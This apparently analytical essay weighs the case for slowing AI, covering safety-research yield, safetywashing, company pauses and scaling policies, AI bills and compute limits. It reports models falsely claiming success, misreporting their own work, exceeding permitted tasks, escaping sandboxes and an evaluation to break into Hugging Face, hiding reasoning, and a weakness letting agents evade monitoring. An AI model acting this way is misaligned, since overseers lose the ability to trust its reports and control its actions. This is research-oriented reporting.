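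OpenAI's models show no steady improvement either. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi judged the model about as aligned as its predecessors. Bowkis and colleagues cite OpenAI figures showing that GPT 5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples on impossible coding tasks. In September, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and went beyond the tasks it had permission to do.

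The cancelled release is evidence that testing can stop a worse model from reaching the public, but also that OpenAI's safety training did not keep up with that model's abilities. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks without giving up. This persistence made it more useful but may also have made it less likely to stop and ask.

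Models may also behave better in tests because they recognise that they are being tested. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, reports that suppressing the internal signs of this recognition in Opus 4.6 modestly increased some forms of misbehaviour. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), one limitation of its August assessment is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If recognition becomes more common, audit scores could improve while behaviour outside the tests does not.

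### Telling safety from capability

Even a real improvement in behaviour may not come from safety research. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything separate from general capability. They collected dozens of models' results on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They then gave each model a single capability score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of results that best accounts for the differences between models. This combination explained about three quarters of the variation. Finally, they calculated how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark.

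Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with general capability. These benchmarks included TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, so developers could improve their results on it just by building stronger models. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, stronger models were rated less safe because they knew more. Ren and colleagues warned that developers could present ordinary capability gains as safety progress, which they called safetywashing.

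In Gan's terms, an improvement that comes automatically with greater capability counts toward the stronger model's hazard, not toward the safety yield. A pause would not produce more such improvements, because capability would not increase.

But a correlation between capability and safety scores across models can also hide real safety work, because the companies that build the strongest models may also spend the most on making them safe. The correlation would then reflect the companies' resources, and researchers who dismissed every safety benchmark that correlates with capability would underestimate how much protection safety research provides.

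Later work separates the two better. MASK, a 2025 benchmark by some of the same researchers, tests what a model believes before pressuring it to say something else, so that ignorance doesn't count as dishonesty. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Chen and colleagues cite MASK as an example of a measure of deception. Their experiment avoids much of the problem by comparing the same model before and after training. Their check rules out losses of capability but not gains, though half an hour of training on one fault is unlikely to have made a model much more capable in general.

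The 2026 system cards don't show a simple relationship between capability and alignment either. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 was less well aligned than stronger recent models, as the correlation would predict. But Opus 5 did better on the audit than Mythos 5, although Anthropic considered it no more capable overall. The stronger Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5. GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable than its predecessor and less reliable about its limits. The cases are few, and the developers ran most of the tests themselves, but the results suggest that capability alone does not make a model behave well, which leaves room for safety research to make a difference.

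### Studying the most capable models

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress so that developers could spend the time on safety. In Gan's summary, Amodei's reason is that safety researchers who work with current models can learn much more in a year than they could with the weaker models of the early 2020s. The models can do some of the research, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment, and they have faults that weaker models lack. Researchers can't learn how to stop a model from breaking into computer systems by studying one that is unable to do it. Bostrom's advice to pause once the system exists also assumes that researchers learn more from more capable systems.

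Chen and colleagues tried a small version of this. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours correcting an early version of the slightly stronger Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet used about 2,400 training examples, and the corrected model scored 65% on an automated audit, against 72% for the finished Opus 4.8. Sonnet had been working to improve results on that audit throughout, so the comparison favours the corrected model. Nobody tested whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

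The opposing argument is that the most capable models are also the most dangerous to study. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation. In external tests, Mythos 5.1 used a weakness in its restricted environment to read files outside it, an incident Anthropic rated low-severity. It was also unusually good at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing hidden tasks, so it may be harder to monitor. Reading a model's reasoning is one of the main ways researchers detect bad intentions. If that method becomes less reliable with stronger models, safety research could yield less as the danger rises.

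Safety research could also become slower. Chen and colleagues' agents could try hundreds of ideas because each needed about half an hour of training. Some serious faults may appear only when an AI system works for days, so each attempt to correct one would take much longer. Safety research could keep progressing but fall behind capability research, whose results are easier to check.

Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of Bowkis and colleagues' paper, doubts that lessons from current models will carry over to superhuman ones. He told Tom Reed in June 2026 that all the evidence comes from models that are still weaker than people in important ways, and that he expects an abrupt change when models surpass their supervisors. At Google DeepMind, he had worked on a model that mostly avoided racist statements when it answered questions. After the team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist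 poems. His new organisation, Resolution, plans to use mathematics and small experiments to study problems that should arise only in superhuman models. This would avoid the danger of working with such models, but the theory could only really be tested against their behaviour.

### From discovery to use

A safety method protects people only if developers use it. Suppose three companies contribute equally to the hazard, and a new method halves the hazard from any company that adopts it. If all three adopt it, the total hazard falls by half, but if only one does, it falls by a sixth. The models in the previous section leave out adoption and treat safety knowledge as protective as soon as someone discovers it.

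Developers are most likely to adopt safety methods that have few drawbacks. Chen and colleagues' methods need little training and largely preserve measured capability, so a developer has few commercial reasons to reject them. Their results don't cover methods that make a model slower or less useful, because they excluded those that clearly reduced its measured abilities. Irving thinks that developers could use safer algorithms that run two to ten times more slowly during a temporary pause. Companies competing for customers would have a strong reason to avoid that slowdown.

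Some evidence suggests that developers accept smaller sacrifices. Anthropic runs filters on its latest models that block dangerous requests in biology and cybersecurity, and admits that they also block harmless ones. It is working to reduce these errors, and vetted customers can get versions with looser restrictions. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic added a test with no permitted solution to see whether a model would break the rules. OpenAI gave up a planned product launch. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said safety and alignment involve a trade-off, since an agent that always stops at an obstacle is less useful.

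These examples are measures that two companies under intense public attention chose to announce. Nobody has published a list of effective safety methods that developers considered too expensive, so the share of known methods that developers use is as uncertain as the yield.

### What would change the estimate

The most informative result would be for a safety method developed on one generation of models to work unchanged on a much stronger generation. Independent auditors would need to run the tests, and the improvement would have to last through further training. Success would support the assumption that lessons from early models protect against later ones. If the method failed, even a very productive year of early research might provide little protection.

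Auditors could also predict before release which kinds of misbehaviour will appear in ordinary use, and how often. The incidents of 2026 lower the estimate because they showed how much existing audits missed. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less serious behaviour, such as evading restrictions on data and submitting a sensitive form on a real website. If audits predicted cases like these accurately, their other results would deserve more trust, though another serious incident that they missed would reduce it.

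More precise figures from actual use would improve the estimate. Anthropic found attempts to get around safeguards in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses for both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, which is too coarse to show whether the rate rose or fell. A falling rate on comparable tasks would raise the estimate, especially if it fell after a specific change in training. Anthropic suspects that changes in training have made one fault, which it calls biased reasoning, less common in its models. It could test this by training two models that differ only in those changes.

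Higher scores on familiar benchmarks should barely change the estimate of how much protection safety research provides, particularly if models misbehave more when researchers prevent them from recognising the test. Evidence about costs could matter more. If a developer had a method that clearly worked but doubled the price of running its models, its decision whether to use the method would indicate how much the laboratory result would protect people in practice.

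## Whether rules and promises are adopted and kept

The worked example of a compute cap used invented probabilities of adoption and compliance. Real evidence on adoption comes mainly from what happened to earlier AI bills, and evidence on compliance from how well companies have kept past promises.

### What became of the AI bills

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most expensive AI models. It would have required developers to write a safety plan before training such a model, keep the ability to shut it down and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them.

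A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. It omits the earlier bill's audits, shutdown requirement and ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with a similar ban in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law.

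The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose to society. In 2026 the EU postponed the Act's separate duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as recruitment, until December 2027 and August 2028. The delay was a defeat for the Act's supporters, but it has little effect on how fast anyone builds frontier models. The White House Accord of September 2026 covers internal controls and outside auditors at the six companies that signed it, and has no legal force.

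None of these measures limits how fast a developer may improve its models. SB 1047 came closest because it might have forced a developer to delay a release, though the developer could have kept training. Legislatures have been willing to require disclosure but reluctant to restrict development, so the chance that some AI law passes is a poor guide to the chance that a compute cap passes. A bill that passes without its main restriction does not count as a case of adoption.

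Companies' own practices may have made the disclosure laws easier to pass. Anthropic (2026) claims that voluntary frameworks, including its own, informed SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Anthropic has an interest in taking credit, but Williams and Freund also describe the frameworks as a foundation for these laws in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI. A law that requires what the leading companies already do adds little burden, and it matters mainly if one of them would otherwise stop. Even then, SB 53 lets a developer weaken its framework as long as it publishes the change and a justification.

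Some proposals from people who take the risks seriously are also mainly preparatory. The Institute for Progress makes 23 recommendations, including at least $84 million a year for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation and a data centre designed so that outsiders can verify what happens inside it. It looks for measures worth taking even if the risks turn out to be small. Such measures should be easier to adopt than a cap and could make a later cap easier to enforce, but most would not slow AI development on their own.

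### What caused the slowdown of 2026

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published an essay calling for an international deal to delay superintelligence until 2040. Its authors did not expect quick success. In Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, defended recommending good policies "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen". Days later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Within about two months, OpenAI had paused some of its training and the heads of several leading companies had endorsed a slower pace.

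More than 1,300 employees of frontier developers also signed an open letter that July, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to slow automated AI research deliberately. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The Institute for Progress points out that the letter gives no specific justification for its claims and that "pacing" could mean many different policies. The vague wording probably made the letter easier to sign, but it also means that an executive who endorses pacing hasn't agreed to any particular limit.

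OpenAI has given more than one account of why it slowed down. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, cites both the break-in and early evidence that Astra, a then-unreleased model, might be capable of extremely serious cyberattacks. Sam Altman said the break-in forced the pause. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company also told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the break-in had shown how urgent they were.

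These accounts are easier to reconcile if different measures had different causes. Immediately after the break-in, and clearly because of it, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. But Astra was not involved in the break-in. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI's safety framework, first published in 2023, then required the company to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

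Some slowdown would therefore probably have happened without the break-in, but it might have been shorter, because OpenAI interprets its own framework and a loose interpretation would have been embarrassing after the break-in. The break-in also exposed a monitoring gap that the framework had not closed. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every training run in which a model could use tools.

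The open letter is a less likely direct cause, since it asked governments to act and did not ask OpenAI to stop anything. An earlier and much larger open letter, in March 2023, called for a pause of at least six months, but no leading developer announced one. OpenAI paused again in September 2026 as soon as another of its models got onto the internet, even though there was no new letter.

Advocacy may have mattered more through its slower effect on company frameworks. Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) says that in 2023 he helped METR, a group that evaluates AI models, develop the idea of such frameworks and pitch it to developers. Anthropic adopted the first one, and OpenAI published a broadly similar framework within months. Three years later, a threshold in OpenAI's framework gave the company a reason to slow Astra. A study of advocacy in the summer of 2026 alone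 would miss this effect.

Under any of these explanations, companies could also be acting in their own interest. A developer whose agents have broken into another company risks lawsuits, investigations and the loss of customers, so it has selfish reasons to stop the work that led to the break-in. A limit on all developers could also suit a company that wants to be more careful without falling behind its competitors. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

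If OpenAI slowed Astra as much as it did only because it had a written threshold and had just suffered an embarrassing incident, removing either would have changed the result, so the credit should not be divided into shares that add up to 100%. A commitment that campaigners win in a quiet year may therefore have no visible effect until an incident makes it hard to ignore. OpenAI's incident did much less to change the law. By December it had led to hearings, bills and a voluntary accord, but no federal limit on the pace of development.

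### Promises to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on AI safety, security and public trust. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how far the companies had kept them. They divided the commitments into 30 specific items and gave each company one point for every item that its own documents, published by the end of 2024, showed it had fulfilled. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-item pairs. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

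The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, scored lowest, at 13%. Companies did best on marking AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them, averaging 92%. Half of them got full marks partly because they made no models that generate sound or images, but the other half averaged 84%.

The 16 companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could copy to run the model. They averaged 17%, and 11 scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and no company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

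A low score may reflect secrecy rather than a broken promise. Most of the commitments did not oblige companies to publish evidence, and a company that described its security in detail could help thieves. The scoring was also lenient in some cases. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

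Even a high score doesn't show that the promise changed what a company did. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already suited the first group's business better. All 16 companies published their models' capabilities, which they would have done anyway to attract customers. The results fit a pattern in which companies keep promises that take few resources, are visible or help sales, none of which was true of OpenAI's promise of chips to its Superalignment team.

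A compute cap would resemble the commitment on model weights more than the one on marking images, because it would be expensive to follow and outsiders could not easily see whether a company was complying. Nobody set up a way to monitor the original commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend precise commitments, adapted to each kind of company, with a published report after six months on what each company had done.

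At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies made a more specific promise, to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Williams and Freund count 12 companies, including Anthropic, that had published one by early 2026. Checking whether a company follows its framework requires access to its internal records. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its procedures, but the review doesn't assess whether those procedures made its models safe.

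SB 53 lets California penalize a large developer up to $1 million per violation for ignoring its own framework. That is small compared with what large developers spend. Experts told Fortune that the compute OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Breaking the law would also put a developer's reputation at risk, which may deter it more than the fine.

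### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the first framework of this kind and contained the best-known promise to stop. It set levels of capability and the safeguards that each would need. For example, Anthropic would need stronger protection against misuse and theft before going further with a model that could help people make biological weapons. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fall behind.

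Anthropic's promise always had an exception. At first, the exception applied only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The October 2024 version broadened it, allowing Anthropic to lower its own safeguards if another developer had reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic would also press the US government to act.

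The exception was in a footnote. Williams and Freund think that many people thought the promise was binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. A critic who replied to Karnofsky's post on the forum LessWrong recalled Anthropic employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment that people should hold the company to.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the promise. It kept the safeguards it already had, but turned several more demanding ones into recommendations for the whole industry. These include protecting model weights from thieves working for a state. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress into one:

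- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

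Neither promise applies if several companies are close together and one of them is careless. Anthropic considers that situation likely enough to prepare for, and it is also when a promise to pause would have the greatest downside.

Anthropic's main reason for the change was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer could no longer do safety research on leading models. The thresholds had also proved hard to apply. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that they were safe. In May 2025 it activated stricter safeguards as a precaution. Nine months later, even after supporting a large laboratory trial, it had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

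Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues that a company that stopped on such ambiguous evidence would probably seem to be raising a false alarm and would not persuade others to follow. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to notice danger, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could force it to stop. Anthropic also probably could not have put the next set of safeguards in place in time. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would need protection from state-backed attackers within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide it by then without a pause, potentially of years, or restrictions nearly as severe.

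Anthropic withdrew the promise after 29 months, before it ever had to pause under it. Strictly speaking, the company did not break the promise, because it had always kept the right to revise the policy and it announced the change openly. But that distinction matters little to a government deciding whether it can rely on voluntary restraint, because the company withdrew the promise when it became clear what it would have to give up to keep it.

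Reactions to the change in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy differed mainly over whether the promise had ever been worth much. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi describes the change as abandoning many earlier commitments and treats it as a matter of trust. Yudkowsky commented that he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. A LessWrong reader of the same post asked where Yudkowsky had previously called the policy empty.

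Williams and Freund at first disliked the change but came to view it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that a company will not keep. They value the regular risk reports that the new policy requires, which also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. They still worry that other companies will weaken their commitments without becoming more open, and that Anthropic judges most of its own progress. They add that if competition is the real obstacle, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

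Karnofsky replies to disappointed supporters that a long voluntary pause was never a core goal. He wanted frameworks to make companies build safeguards quickly, to test practices that laws could later require, and to produce agreement about the risks. The old policy had some success with the first goal. He believes that without it, Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to people who try to trick them into helping with chemical or biological weapons. That took sustained work by many teams, some of which had other priorities. His account is not neutral, but it suggests that a voluntary promise can make a company do a good deal of extra engineering, even if it can't make the company give up its competitive position.

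### The pauses of 2026

Five months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, OpenAI began a series of pauses. Most involved reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.

| What stopped | When | How it restarted |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models running code or using internet tools in research clusters | Immediately after the July break-in | OpenAI soon restored a restricted version and reviewed other work case by case |
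| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks, disclosed on 18 August | After OpenAI had strengthened its research systems and monitoring |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Under new safety and security requirements |
| Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 20 September to 1 October | After OpenAI had fixed flaws that its own agents found |

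The dates only partly show how much work stopped. During the August hold on its largest run, OpenAI continued smaller training runs and tests, but a significant number of Astra's other tasks stayed on hold until they could move to more secure systems. Safety research moved first. Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's safety and alignment work, said in August that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal", Forkast reports. Some smaller experimental runs were still waiting on 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

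The September pause began when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. They succeeded in some tests, using previously unknown software flaws to move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and restarted training 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

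Anthropic also paused some training that summer, after the incidents in its own cybersecurity tests. It no longer had a general promise to pause, so a company can evidently make a short stop without one. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the slowing of Astra may have been the first time a frontier developer publicly slowed a model because of its cyber capabilities. It is now much harder to doubt that a leading company would interrupt its most valuable training at all, as a sceptic reasonably could before 2026.

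OpenAI's actions in 2026 don't show what it would do in the sixth month of a year-long pause, with a competitor about to overtake it. Its two-week and 11-day pauses total 25 days, or 7% of a year. If Chinese companies need about a year to catch up with halted American ones, as the AI Futures Project estimates, a two-week stop uses up roughly 4% of that lead, so OpenAI could expect to restart before any rival gained much.

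OpenAI also knew how to solve its problem. It could isolate its systems, extend its monitoring, test the result and restart. Under Anthropic's old policy, a pause could have lasted until the company could protect its models from the most capable states, which nobody knew how to do. A pause meant to last until researchers can show that superhuman AI is safe would have no predictable end either, and a company would find it much harder to explain to its investors and staff than a pause like OpenAI's.

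The continuing burdens that OpenAI accepted are better evidence about long-term compliance. Its new monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the model activity it covers, though the figure varies between tasks. OpenAI has kept this monitoring since restarting its training, so it seems willing to accept a moderate burden for some time. The compute cap described at the start would be a much larger burden, since it would take away most of a developer's compute for capability research.

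A law could make a long pause more likely to hold by binding domestic rivals and by letting someone other than the companies decide when to restart. It would also give companies a reason to look for loopholes, and the AI Futures Project describes some that would apply to a compute cap. A developer could have an outside firm generate training data with the developer's models and then buy the data back, or it could train on records of its customers' use. Either way, compute counted as serving customers would help improve the next model. The AI Futures Project would forbid both practices. It thinks employee interviews, whistleblower protections and harsh penalties might be enough to enforce the rule, though it would still prefer to have auditors inside the companies.

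Even outside reviewers invited by a company may struggle to confirm what it tells them. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot project in 2026. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. The two groups had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training had restarted, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

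## Whether limits on chips and computing slow development

Many proposals to slow AI target compute, partly because outsiders can count chips more easily than they can check whether a company keeps its promises. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) gives several other reasons. Frontier models need vast amounts of computing, and the compute used for the top models grew about 1.5 billion-fold in fourteen years. Regulators can measure a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP) and set a limit before training begins. The supply of chips also depends on very few companies. Nvidia is the leading designer of AI chips, and TSMC manufactures them. Chips are therefore easier to restrict than algorithms, which can spread through a single published paper.

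One of the paper's co-authors belongs to the campaign group PauseAI. Some of the controls the paper recommends, especially those built into chips, are not ready for use. A compute limit has no effect unless developers would otherwise exceed it. Even then, they may make up the difference by using smuggled chips, renting computing power abroad or finding better algorithms.

### What a compute limit costs a developer

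In Gan's model, research speed grows with the square root of compute. Halving a developer's research compute would therefore cut its research speed by about 29%. The compute cap described at the start, which leaves a tenth of the usual research compute, would cut it by 68%.

The delay also depends on how fast total compute grows. Gan's equation gives these lengths for the takeoff period under different limits, assuming compute doubles every six months unless it is frozen.

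| Limit from the start of the takeoff period | Length of the period |
|---|---|
| None (half of compute goes to capability research) | 18 months |
| Research share halved to 25% | 22 months |
| Research share cut to 5% | 33 months |
| Total compute frozen, research share still 50% | 32 months |
| Total compute frozen and research share cut to 5% | 100 months |

A developer capped at a tenth of its usual research share takes less than twice as long, because new chips keep offsetting the cut. Freezing the total stock of chips has almost the same effect as the cap, even if developers can use those chips however they like. Limits on new chips and data centres could therefore matter as much as rules about how developers use the ones they have.

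Safety research would also weaken the compute cap. The AI Futures Project assumes that the 25% of compute reserved for safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% spent on capability research. This would shorten the period in Gan's model from 33 months to 28. The square-root relationship between speed and compute is also an assumption. If speed depended more strongly on compute, every limit in the table would cause a longer delay.

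### How fast better algorithms erode a ceiling

Developers can also get more out of the chips they have by using more efficient algorithms. Researchers measure this as the factor by which the compute needed for a given level of capability falls each year. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a developer limited to 10²⁵ FLOP can, after one year, train a model as capable as one that would have taken 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start, and after two years, one that would have taken 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

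| Efficiency gain per year | Effective compute under a fixed ceiling after two years | Time to make up for half the compute | Time to make up for nine tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 4× | 12 months | 40 months |
| 3× | 9× | 7.6 months | 25 months |
| 10× | 100× | 3.6 months | 12 months |
| 50× | 2,500× | 2.1 months | 7 months |

A developer that makes up for lost compute with better algorithms only returns to the capability it could have reached on the day of the cut. Without the cut, it would have had the same algorithms and more chips. Substitution is therefore a serious problem for a plan to keep AI below a certain level permanently, but it doesn't cancel the delay from a plan to slow AI down.

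If efficiency triples every year, a regulator would have to lower the compute ceiling by two thirds each year to keep the same capability out of reach. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel revise the ceiling regularly, using tests to see when a model matches earlier performance with less compute. As the ceiling fell, it would gradually cover smaller developers, which are more numerous and harder to monitor.

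### Why the efficiency estimates differ

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports estimates of the yearly gain ranging from about 1.1 to 300 times. Its own best estimate is 10 times, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, show where some of the uncertainty comes from. They combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks to place every model on one scale of capability, *C*. They then assumed that

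*C* = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*,

where *k* is the capability that extra compute adds and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods, using three generations of its Llama models. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

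The estimated yearly gain depends heavily on *k*, because if extra compute adds little capability, better algorithms must account for more of the progress. Using Llama 2 alone gives a yearly gain of 4 times, while using Llama 3.1 alone gives 20 times. Across the three generations, the estimates range from 1 to 50 times.

Some studies also measure catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to reach a level of capability falls after one developer has reached it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that studies restrictions on AI, tracks the model that reached each level with the least compute between 2023 and 2025. It finds that the compute required fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. Developers who are catching up can use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's output, but the leader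 has no stronger model to learn from. The catch-up rate is the relevant one for controls on a country that is behind, while the effect of a ceiling on the leading developers depends on the slower rate at the frontier.

All these studies rely on poor data. Developers often keep their training compute secret, models can improve more on benchmarks than at real work, and the later stages of training are hard to include.

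### Whether a compute limit slows algorithms too

The table of efficiency gains assumes that algorithms improve at the same rate whatever happens to compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give reasons to doubt that assumption. An earlier study had estimated that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed well-known improvements from small models and measured how much more compute the models then needed to perform as well. Together, the improvements they tested made the models less than 10 times as efficient.

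Much larger savings came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, and those savings grew with scale. In Epoch AI's account of the experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Much of the apparently steady progress in algorithms may therefore come from a few old ideas that became more valuable as companies bought more chips. If so, a ceiling on compute would also reduce the gains from algorithms, and developers would find it harder to substitute better algorithms for compute than the 10-times or 50-times rows suggest.

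The largest models in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the conclusions about modern systems extrapolate by about five orders of magnitude. But those conclusions are consistent with a survey of past advances in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, which finds that the largest advances needed a great deal of compute to develop and test.

Developers facing a limit on computing could still keep improving their training data. Epoch AI notes that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, and attributes this more to data than to scale. However, making artificial training data also takes compute.

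### Projections with less compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes the closest connection between compute and algorithms. It forecasts the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In the paper's model, researchers discover better algorithms by running experiments, and only the compute for those experiments limits how fast they discover them. Because the time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, halving the growth rate of compute in the model also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

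They applied this to OpenAI's own forecast of its compute spending, in which growth slows after about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins.

The model's dates are probably too late. They assume that the time horizon doubles every seven months, but Ho and colleagues cite evidence that the doubling time may have shortened to about four months in 2024. The model also rules out by assumption the possibility that AI systems speed up research enough to make progress explosive without more chips. Many supporters of a compute cap worry about that possibility more than any other.

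The models differ most on what would happen if compute stopped growing. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, growth in the time horizon would gradually slow to zero. Ho and colleagues estimate that frontier capability rises by 0.55 units a year and would still rise by about 0.3 (range 0.1 to 0.5), just over half as fast, if training compute were fixed. In Gan's model, AI's growing contribution to its own development keeps progress accelerating, but the takeoff period lasts 32 months instead of 18. No government has ever frozen compute, so there is no direct evidence of which model is closest.

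### Export controls on China

The nearest thing to a test is the export controls that the United States began imposing in 2022 to keep advanced AI chips from China. Their stated aim is to slow Chinese AI that could have military uses, so they target one country's development rather than AI as a whole. They are still good evidence of how well a government can restrict chips.

dpa-AFX's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips* describes two ways around the controls. Smugglers buy chips for supposed use in another country and send them on to China. According to one American indictment, smugglers used hair dryers to move serial-number labels from real servers to dummies, so that inspectors would not notice that the real ones had gone. Chinese companies have also rented computing in foreign data centres full of Nvidia chips, for example in Malaysia.

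According to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*, a study found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models that suggest their developers trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The United States has never allowed exports of these chips to China. The patterns support earlier claims by American officials, but they can't show how many chips the developers used. They may not be evidence of smuggling either, since a company could have rented the chips abroad.

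The rules have also changed repeatedly. In 2025 President Trump approved sales to China of the H200, a chip two generations behind Nvidia's best. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of chips from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, then announced on 17 November that it had stopped. Those sales were worth more than half of what Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spent on training in all of 2025.

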